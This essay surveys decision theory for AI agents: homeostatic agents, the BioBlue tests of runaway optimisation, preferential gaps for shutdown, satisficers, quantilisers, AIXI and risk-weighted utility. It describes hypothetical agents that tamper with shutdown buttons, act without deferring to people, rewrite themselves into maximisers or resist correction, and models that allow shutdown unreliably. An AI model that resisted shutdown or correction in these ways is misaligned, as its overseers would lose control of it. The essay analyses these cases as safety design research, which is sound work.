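Engineers have built small agents that regulate themselves. The agent in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) learned to keep two resources close to their targets at once. This design may limit what an agent can do. *Structural Plasticity as Active Inference* (2025) describes an agent whose design suits balancing a pole on a cart, but questions whether the agent could leave a stable state to reach a distant goal.

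Language models have no such targets built in, so a developer would have to state them in the instructions. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could follow such instructions. Each model played ten games of 100 steps in each of four settings. At each step, it saw the full history and its score for every goal.

In the simplest homeostatic game, each model chose how much to add to a single quantity that also drifted at random. It earned one point for each unit it added. If the quantity was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost ten points for every unit of that distance, or 110 points at a distance of 11 units. Both models mostly kept the quantity close to the target.

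When they had two independent quantities to manage, both models often kept increasing one of them far past its target. In one game, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps and then kept adding to the second quantity until it was more than 200 above its target of 100. In another, it added increasing amounts, up to 325 in a single step, and finished almost 11,000 above the target. It had successfully waited and done nothing when it had only one quantity to manage.

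In another game, the models were supposed to grow two totals together, with diminishing returns from each. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped adding to one total after ten steps and finished with 154 in that total and 1,076 in the other. Telling the models to balance the totals reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the models behaved like runaway optimisers, but they also consider that the models may have been copying their own recent moves. A model that has just added 20, 25 and 30 may add 35 because that continues the pattern, not because it is aiming at a large total. Copying would explain the steadily growing amounts well, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The paper also gives examples rather than overall failure rates, and current models are far more capable than the ones tested. The results are still a reason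 to test a machine's balance over long runs, since most of these failures would not have appeared in the first few steps.

### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

Other designers want to change how a machine compares outcomes, so that it has no reason to resist being switched off. Thornley has proved that this is hard with ordinary preferences. An agent that prefers its shutdown button unpressed will try to stop anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get someone to press it. An agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

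In 2024 Thornley proposed designing an agent with preferential gaps, which he had already defended against money-pump arguments. The agent would have ordinary preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but no preference between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times.

Suppose that a delivery robot can tamper with its button, which takes long enough to cost it one parcel:

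| | Chance of shutdown at noon | Parcels if it stops at noon | Parcels if it runs until evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 4 | 9 |
| Tamper with it | 5% | 3 | 8 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of parcels will tamper with the button, because tampering raises that number from 6.5 to 7.75. Thornley's agent compares tampering with not tampering separately for shutdown at noon and shutdown in the evening. It leaves the button alone, because doing so gives it one more parcel in each case and it has no preference about how likely each shutdown time is.

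To guarantee this choice, the agent needs both the gaps and a rule against taking an option that is worse for every shutdown time. The rule would not forbid tampering that left the agent no worse off, so the proposal relies on resistance nearly always having some downside for the agent. Thornley and his colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid worlds towards such preferences by reducing their reward when they repeatedly choose the same length of run. This falls far short of training a language model to keep these gaps in unfamiliar situations.

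*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) argues that incomplete preferences, mainly those of the person the machine serves, are necessary for safety. In the paper's setting, a robot can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to a person who may allow the plan or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the person always judges correctly, deferring to her has an expected value of 6, because she will stop the plan when it is bad. But if she judges wrongly 45% of the time, deferring is worth only 1.5, so the robot will act without her.

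Developers usually train models on people's choices between two answers and don't let them call the answers incomparable. Someone who finds them incomparable but has to choose may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes this person's preferences are complete will treat the switch as an error, and so have less reason to defer to them. The conclusion is convincing within this setting, but it supports letting people report gaps in their preferences, not Thornley's plan to give the machine incomplete preferences.

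For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues give obedience absolute priority. The robot first compares plans by whether they obey a shutdown instruction, and considers parcels only to break ties. No number of parcels can outweigh disobedience, so the robot's preferences violate the continuity axiom. The rule is clear when the robot knows what the instruction is, but if it is uncertain, it could spend all day checking the button's wiring to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of missing a command. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that such a priority is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences.

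Current language models don't reliably have this priority. The paper describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which most models followed instructions to allow shutdown less often when the instructions were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message, even though the system prompt should take precedence.

### Whether such a machine would stay as designed

A machine that can rewrite itself or build others might undo any of these designs. Armstrong argued that a satisficer could easily do so by turning itself into a maximiser. This change never lowers its expected utility, because a satisficer sometimes settles for less than the highest available. If its own plan for reaching the threshold is complicated, rewriting itself may be the easiest way to succeed.

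A commenter on the post gave an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5 on average and misses her target. As a maximiser she would wait for the ten and expect nine on average, which meets her target, so she rewrites herself as one.

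Sally needs to rewrite herself only because she chooses one step at a time. If she could commit to a complete strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the nine. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer that commits to a complete strategy in advance already behaves like a maximiser. It does in this game, but when several strategies reach the target, it can still choose one that falls short of the maximum.

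Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to become a maximiser. Armstrong answered that becoming one would also satisfy it, so nothing would prevent the change. That makes satisficers unsafe to rely on, but it doesn't show that they want to become maximisers.

Quantilisers are better protected than satisficers because, as MIRI points out, maximising can be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilise. If one in a million actions in the base distribution would hand control to a maximiser, a 1% quantiliser will take such an action at most one time in ten thousand. The protection depends on whose actions the base distribution imitates. AI engineers build powerful optimisers as part of their job, so a quantiliser based on their actions might do the same fairly often.

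A machine with target ranges has a reason to preserve them. If its target is 100 paperclips in stock, a successor that made as many as possible would overshoot it. In a reply about sub-agents in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas adds that building a sub-agent takes resources and that the original agent remains responsible for what the sub-agent does. But a machine with a badly chosen range would have the same reason to resist its owners' attempts to correct it.

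The case of incomplete preferences is less settled. The pizza committee could gain by agreeing in advance how to fill the gaps in its preferences, and a machine might gain in a similar way. Thornley's delivery robot would not gain just by acquiring a preference for running until evening. It would then give up parcels to avoid shutdown, which is worse by its present preferences whenever the shutdown comes. Whether a more capable machine would find a change that would benefit it depends on what other gaps its preferences have and what trades it encounters.

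Developers may also remove the limits, as Anthropic did when it left some exercises in accepting failure out of Claude Mythos 5's training. A quantiliser performs worse than a maximiser on every task where the best action is also safe, so its owners would have a reason to keep lowering q, and each reduction would weaken the guarantee.

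## Why decision theory keeps the maximiser

Decision theorists have known for decades that people aren't expected utility maximisers, but most still use the model. They use it to judge decisions, to compare the aims of different agents, to infer what someone wants from what she does, and to prove theorems. None of these uses requires a perfect maximiser to exist, but each has its own conditions.

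### Judging a decision

Suppose a farmer's utility from a sum of money is the square root of the amount in pounds. A merchant offers her £8,100 for her crop today. If she waits a month, she has an even chance of getting £14,400 or £2,500. Selling now gives her a utility of 90, and waiting gives her an expected utility of 0.5 × 120 + 0.5 × 50 = 85, so she should sell.

If she waits, she makes a mistake that costs her the equivalent of £875, because a score of 85 is worth the same to her as £7,225 for certain. Waiting is a mistake even if the price rises and she ends up with £14,400, because she couldn't have known that it would. If the merchant had offered only £7,300, waiting would still have been a mistake, but a £75 one. AI researchers use "regret" to mean the gap in utility between what an agent does and the best it could have done. Here, her regret is 5 points.

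The calculation needs a utility function that doesn't come from the decision being judged. If we took the farmer's waiting as proof that she likes gambling, we would fit a different curve and her waiting would no longer count as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dispute about where else the function could come from. Constructivists define a person's utility function by her preferences, so they can fault her only for inconsistency. Their opponents accept other evidence, such as her own sense of how much each outcome matters to her. On either view, a poisoner who measures the dose carefully meets the standard, because it covers only how well people pursue their aims.

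The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the axioms justify the standard for people who may care about anything at all. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that an agent has preferences over every lottery between outcomes. If outcomes include everything she cares about, some of those lotteries make no sense. For the mother with one treat and two children, a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat handed over. The theorem requires her to have preferences about a lottery that is certain to give Abigail a treat won in a fair toss, and no such lottery can exist. This is an objection to the proof, so the farmer's sums still hold if there is another reason to accept the formula.

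### Comparing different agents

A utility function lets us describe and compare agents' aims without knowing how the agents decide. Suppose a cycle courier will accept an extra one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a parcel to save two minutes, while a delivery robot will do so only to save ten. Losing a parcel is then as bad as 2,000 minutes of delay by the courier's standards and 10,000 by the robot's, so the robot gives parcels five times as much weight relative to time. Biologists compare species in much the same way when they measure how much food foragers get per minute.

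The comparison works only if each agent has a steady rate of exchange. A courier who is reckless before lunch and careful afterwards has two rates, and their average doesn't accurately describe the courier's behaviour at either time.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) warns that the shared vocabulary can also hide differences. AI researchers use "reward" to mean how desirable a state is in itself, a biological signal that promotes learning, a state's usefulness as a step towards something else, or a goal. Two systems can have the same reward function even though it is a goal for one and only a training signal for the other.

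The usual reward function is also limited because it scores each step using only the current state s and the action a, then adds up the scores, R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …. Suppose a man hands his friend £20. Whether he is keeping a promise depends on what he said last week, so the function can't reward promise-keeping unless today's state includes a record of that conversation. A utility function over whole histories can reward it directly, but without further restrictions such a function can fit any behaviour.

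### Working out what someone wants

When developers train language models on people's choices between two answers, they assume that a utility function lies behind the choices. The usual assumption is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing option c is proportional to

e^(β × expected utility of c).

If β is 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best option.

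Suppose a commuter takes the train on 73% of days and the bus on 27%. The formula then gives

β × (utility of train − utility of bus) = ln(73/27) ≈ 1.

Her choices determine only the product of β and how much more she likes the train than the bus. She may like the train slightly more and choose carefully, or like it far more and choose carelessly. If β can be negative, she may even prefer the bus and keep choosing what she likes less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out this last possibility. Ruling it out requires some assumption about her errors.

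Boltzmann rationality is a poor assumption when errors are systematic. If a diner always orders the first dish on the menu, a Boltzmann model implies that she strongly prefers whichever dish is listed first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using resource-rational analysis instead. An observer would then consider that she finds reading menus tedious, and would learn more about her tastes from the one evening when she read the whole menu before ordering.

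An observer who already knows an agent's aims can work out its beliefs. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments and is scored on cures. Suppose treatment X can cure only patients with a certain hidden condition, and treatment Y only patients without it. An experimenter varies how common the condition is and tells the agent each time. If the agent switches from Y to X when 40% of patients have the condition, the two treatments must look equally good at that point, so

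0.4 × X's cure rate = 0.6 × Y's cure rate.

The agent therefore chooses as if X were 1.5 times as effective on the patients it suits as Y is on the others.

Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has low regret under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, an observer can almost always recover from its behaviour an approximate causal model of whatever affects its score. If the agent has zero regret, the model is exact. The theorem doesn't establish that the agent contains this model. It assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function and that the agent's decision doesn't alter the conditions that determine its score. An observer who knows neither the agent's aims nor its beliefs can't determine both from behaviour alone. For example, a man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect sunshine or enjoy getting wet.

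### Hutter's universal agent

The most ambitious maximiser in decision theory is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI starts with no information about its surroundings. It gives every environment that a computer program could generate a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. If a 20-bit program and a 25-bit program have predicted everything equally well so far, AIXI gives the first 32 times the weight of the second. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account all the actions that could follow.

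No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Theorists value it because they can prove things about it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extended AIXI from rewards to other utility functions. The new version can score whole histories of actions and observations without a reward signal. Part of the motive was that the original agent would arguably seek power at its makers' expense, whatever rewards they gave it.

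Wyeth and Hutter prove that this agent has a best policy if its utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. In one of their examples, the agent gets a single reward the first time it takes a certain action, worth 1 − 1/t at step t. Acting at step 2 earns 0.5, acting at step 100 earns 0.99, and never acting earns nothing. Acting one step later always earns more, so no policy maximises utility.

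They also had to decide how the agent should treat programs that stop making predictions. The agent could take this to mean that it dies at that point, or that it doesn't know what comes next and should assume the worst. Suppose a safe action always earns 1, while a risky one has an even chance of earning 2 or ending the predictions. The first step counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the end of predictions means death, but 4/3 if it means ignorance and the lowest possible reward is 1. A maximiser therefore plays safe under the first interpretation and takes the risk under the second. The formula for maximising is the same in both cases, so the agent's behaviour depends on which interpretation the theorist chooses.

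A further problem is that AIXI has no hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI, because it considers only environments that a program could generate and AIXI isn't a program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-wrote, presents ideal agents that don't have this gap. These agents treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions as well as what they will observe.

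Suppose two identical copies of an AI each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats its twin's choice as independent, with probability p of cooperation, expects 3p from cooperating and 1 + 4p from defecting. The second is always larger, so it defects. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence that its twin will choose the same expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Both maximise expected payoff, but they use different probabilities. A theorem about the ideal maximiser may therefore depend on which of these agents the theorist considers ideal.

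### What ease of proof is worth

In an online discussion of whether the maximiser is a good model of dangerous AI, one participant said the model is popular because nobody has an equally developed theory of agents that pursue goals without maximising expected utility, so people don't really know how to reason about them. Another added that a wider class of agents has fewer fixed properties to build on, whereas a maximiser might plausibly stay the same when it can rewrite itself. If researchers can't make this simplified agent safe, they have little reason to expect success with a messier one.

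These are good reasons to study maximisers, but they aren't evidence that real systems resemble them. Theorems are often easy to prove because their assumptions remove complications that may determine how a real system behaves. A physicist can ignore friction because she can estimate how much it would change the answer. Most theorems about maximisers come with no such estimate, though Richens and Everitt's theorem offers something similar by bounding the error in the recovered model in terms of the agent's regret.

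Limited computing power may also give an agent a reason to break the axioms, not just leave it slightly short of the ideal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara about a large class of utility functions that are too complex to maximise in a reasonable time. An agent with one of these functions can get close to the maximum only if it breaks the axioms. An agent that does better by its own utility function may therefore look less like a maximiser.

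Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather predict AI behaviour from how developers train the systems, from what is economically competitive, or from what limited computation allows. Predictions from training are more specific than anything the axioms imply, but their accuracy depends on how well we can guess which training methods developers will use.

### Agents as active predictors

Levine sets the maximiser beside an account of agency from theoretical neuroscience, called active inference. Here an agent has a goal distribution g, which gives a probability to each observation it might receive, with higher probabilities for the ones it wants. Its surprise at an observation x, measured against this goal, is −log g(x). The agent picks the policy with the lowest value of

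expected surprise − expected information about the hidden state of the world.

Suppose a creature's goal distribution gives 90% to feeling warm and 10% to feeling cold. Feeling warm carries 0.15 bits of surprise, and feeling cold carries 3.32. Without a coat, the creature has an even chance of being cold, so its average surprise is 1.74 bits. With a coat, the chance of being cold is 10% and the average falls to 0.47 bits, so it wears the coat.

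An expected utility maximiser with u(x) = log g(x) would do the same. Levine shows that minimising expected surprise is always equivalent to maximising some utility function that depends only on observations and adds up over time. Any bounded utility function on observations can also be rewritten as a goal distribution, so this part of the theory is utility maximisation in different notation.

The important difference is the information term. A maximiser values information only if it may lead to better decisions later. The creature values it directly, and would accept about a 16-percentage-point higher chance of being cold for half a bit of information it might never use. Levine describes this as a substitute for long-range planning that takes little computation. Valuing information directly also helps to answer the old objection that an agent trying to avoid surprise would shut itself in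 a dark, quiet room. The goal distribution provides the rest of the answer, because a creature that expects to be fed finds an empty room surprising.

Active predictors also revise their beliefs differently. Exact updating requires a sum over every possible state of the world, which is often too long to compute. The active predictor instead considers only a limited family of simple beliefs and picks the belief q that minimises the free energy,

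F = (how badly q approximates the exact answer) + (the agent's surprise at what it has just observed).

The second term doesn't depend on q, so lowering F brings q closer to the exact answer, and the agent can calculate F without the long sum. If the family included every possible belief, this would be exact updating again. Unlike expected utility theory, the theory therefore includes the agent's limits in its definition, but it still has the agent choose whatever gets the best score.

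### Values without an exchange rate

Some critics reject the maximiser even as an ideal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have a preferential gap between the two. If she does, a utility function would impose a rate of exchange between freedom and security that she doesn't have. They also cite experiments in which people's preferences turned out to be incomplete.

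They deny that such a person is irrational, relying on Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps and on a more formal version that Petersen published in 2023. They hold that rationality requires only that the gaps in her preferences could be filled without contradiction. Gustafsson's objection to such policies applies here too.

An AI assistant that earns 10 points for completing an easy request and 4 for a hard one, and maximises its total, has a reason to steer its user towards easy requests. To avoid this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give the assistant complete preferences between courses of events that contain the same sequence of requests, and no preferences between courses that contain different sequences. It would work hard at each task but have no preference about which task it got. Within a single sequence of requests, it could still be an ordinary maximiser. The design extends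 Thornley's shutdown proposal, and they admit that nobody yet knows how to build it at scale.

### Risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak objects to the way expected utility theory treats caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first, but won't risk a guaranteed cup without a very large possible gain. Expected utility theory can explain both choices only by saying that the second cup is worth less than the first, which is false for the drinker who would enjoy them equally.

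In Buchak's theory, published in 2013, an agent has a risk function r as well as utilities and probabilities. List the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

The agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) uses the example of an even bet between losing 100 and winning 200. The bet's expected value is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50. With r(p) = p², it is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so a cautious agent turns it down even though every unit is worth the same to her.

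The same risk function can fit Allais's choices. Let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2:

| Option | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|
| A: $1m for certain | 1 |
| B: 10% chance of $5m, 89% of $1m, 1% of nothing | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of $1m | 0.11² = 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of $5m | 2 × 0.10² = 0.02 |

She picks A and D, as many people do. Prospect theory also weights outcomes by their rank, but Kahneman and Tversky offered it as a description of people, while Buchak argues that such choices can be rational. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) makes the weaker claim that Buchak's theory is better than expected utility for interpreting real people. Under her theory, two people with the same beliefs and utilities can value a gamble differently because their attitudes to risk differ, so an observer has to infer risk attitudes from behaviour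 as well as beliefs and utilities. Buchak's representation theorem shows that a rich enough set of preferences fixes all three, apart from the arbitrary scale of utility.

Because this agent breaks the independence axiom, she may refuse free information. Suppose that before she chooses between A and B, someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is among the 11 on which the two options differ. If it is, B becomes a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, which is worth about 1.65 to her. The certain million is worth 1, so she would take B. If it isn't, the options are identical. Accepting the information therefore amounts to choosing B, which is worth 0.9901 to her beforehand. She would rather stay ignorant and take A, which is worth 1. An ordinary maximiser with fixed aims never has a reason to refuse free information that affects only her choice.

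Buchak's theory nevertheless keeps most of the maximising idea. The agent can rank any two options, gives each option a single score, and chooses the one with the highest score. We can still measure how much worse a mistaken choice is than the best one, in risk-weighted units.

### Sets of utility functions

The other alternative keeps independence and gives up completeness. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether completeness was an appropriate idealisation, and the economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote both remarks and study agents described by a set of utility functions U, where

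L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every u in U.

If the utility functions in the set rank two options differently, the agent has a preferential gap between them. If the set contains only one function, the model is the ordinary theory.

Not every incomplete preference can be described by a set of utility functions. McCarthy and colleagues prove that independence and a form of continuity are enough when there are finitely or countably many outcomes, but not in general. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) proves that the set is essentially unique when it exists. The theory of weaker agents is therefore more developed than its critics in the online discussion suggested, at least for describing preferences.

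It is less settled about what to choose. Take someone with two ways of weighing up careers, one that emphasises interesting work and one that emphasises security:

| Career | By interest | By security |
|---|---|---|
| Musician | 10 | 0 |
| Accountant | 0 | 10 |
| Music teacher | 6 | 6 |

One proposed rule, E-admissibility, allows any option that is best according to at least one function in the set. It allows the first two careers and forbids teaching. A looser rule, maximality, allows any option that no single alternative beats on every function, so it allows all three careers.

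E-admissibility can allow different choices under two descriptions of the same preferences. Suppose we add a third function, the average of the other two. Her preferences stay the same, because any option that scores higher on both original functions also scores higher on their average. But teaching scores 6 on the new function and the other careers score 5, so the rule now allows teaching. To avoid this, we have to agree to include all such averages from the start.

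Each function in the set is an ordinary expected utility function, so this theory keeps the formula that Buchak changes, but it drops the idea that there is always a highest score to aim for. Some choices are still mistakes under this theory. If she became a clerk, a job worth 3 by interest and 5 by security, she would have done better as a teacher on both scales, by 3 points on one and 1 on the other. The theory doesn't rank becoming a musician against becoming an accountant, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would say that there is no correct ranking of the two.
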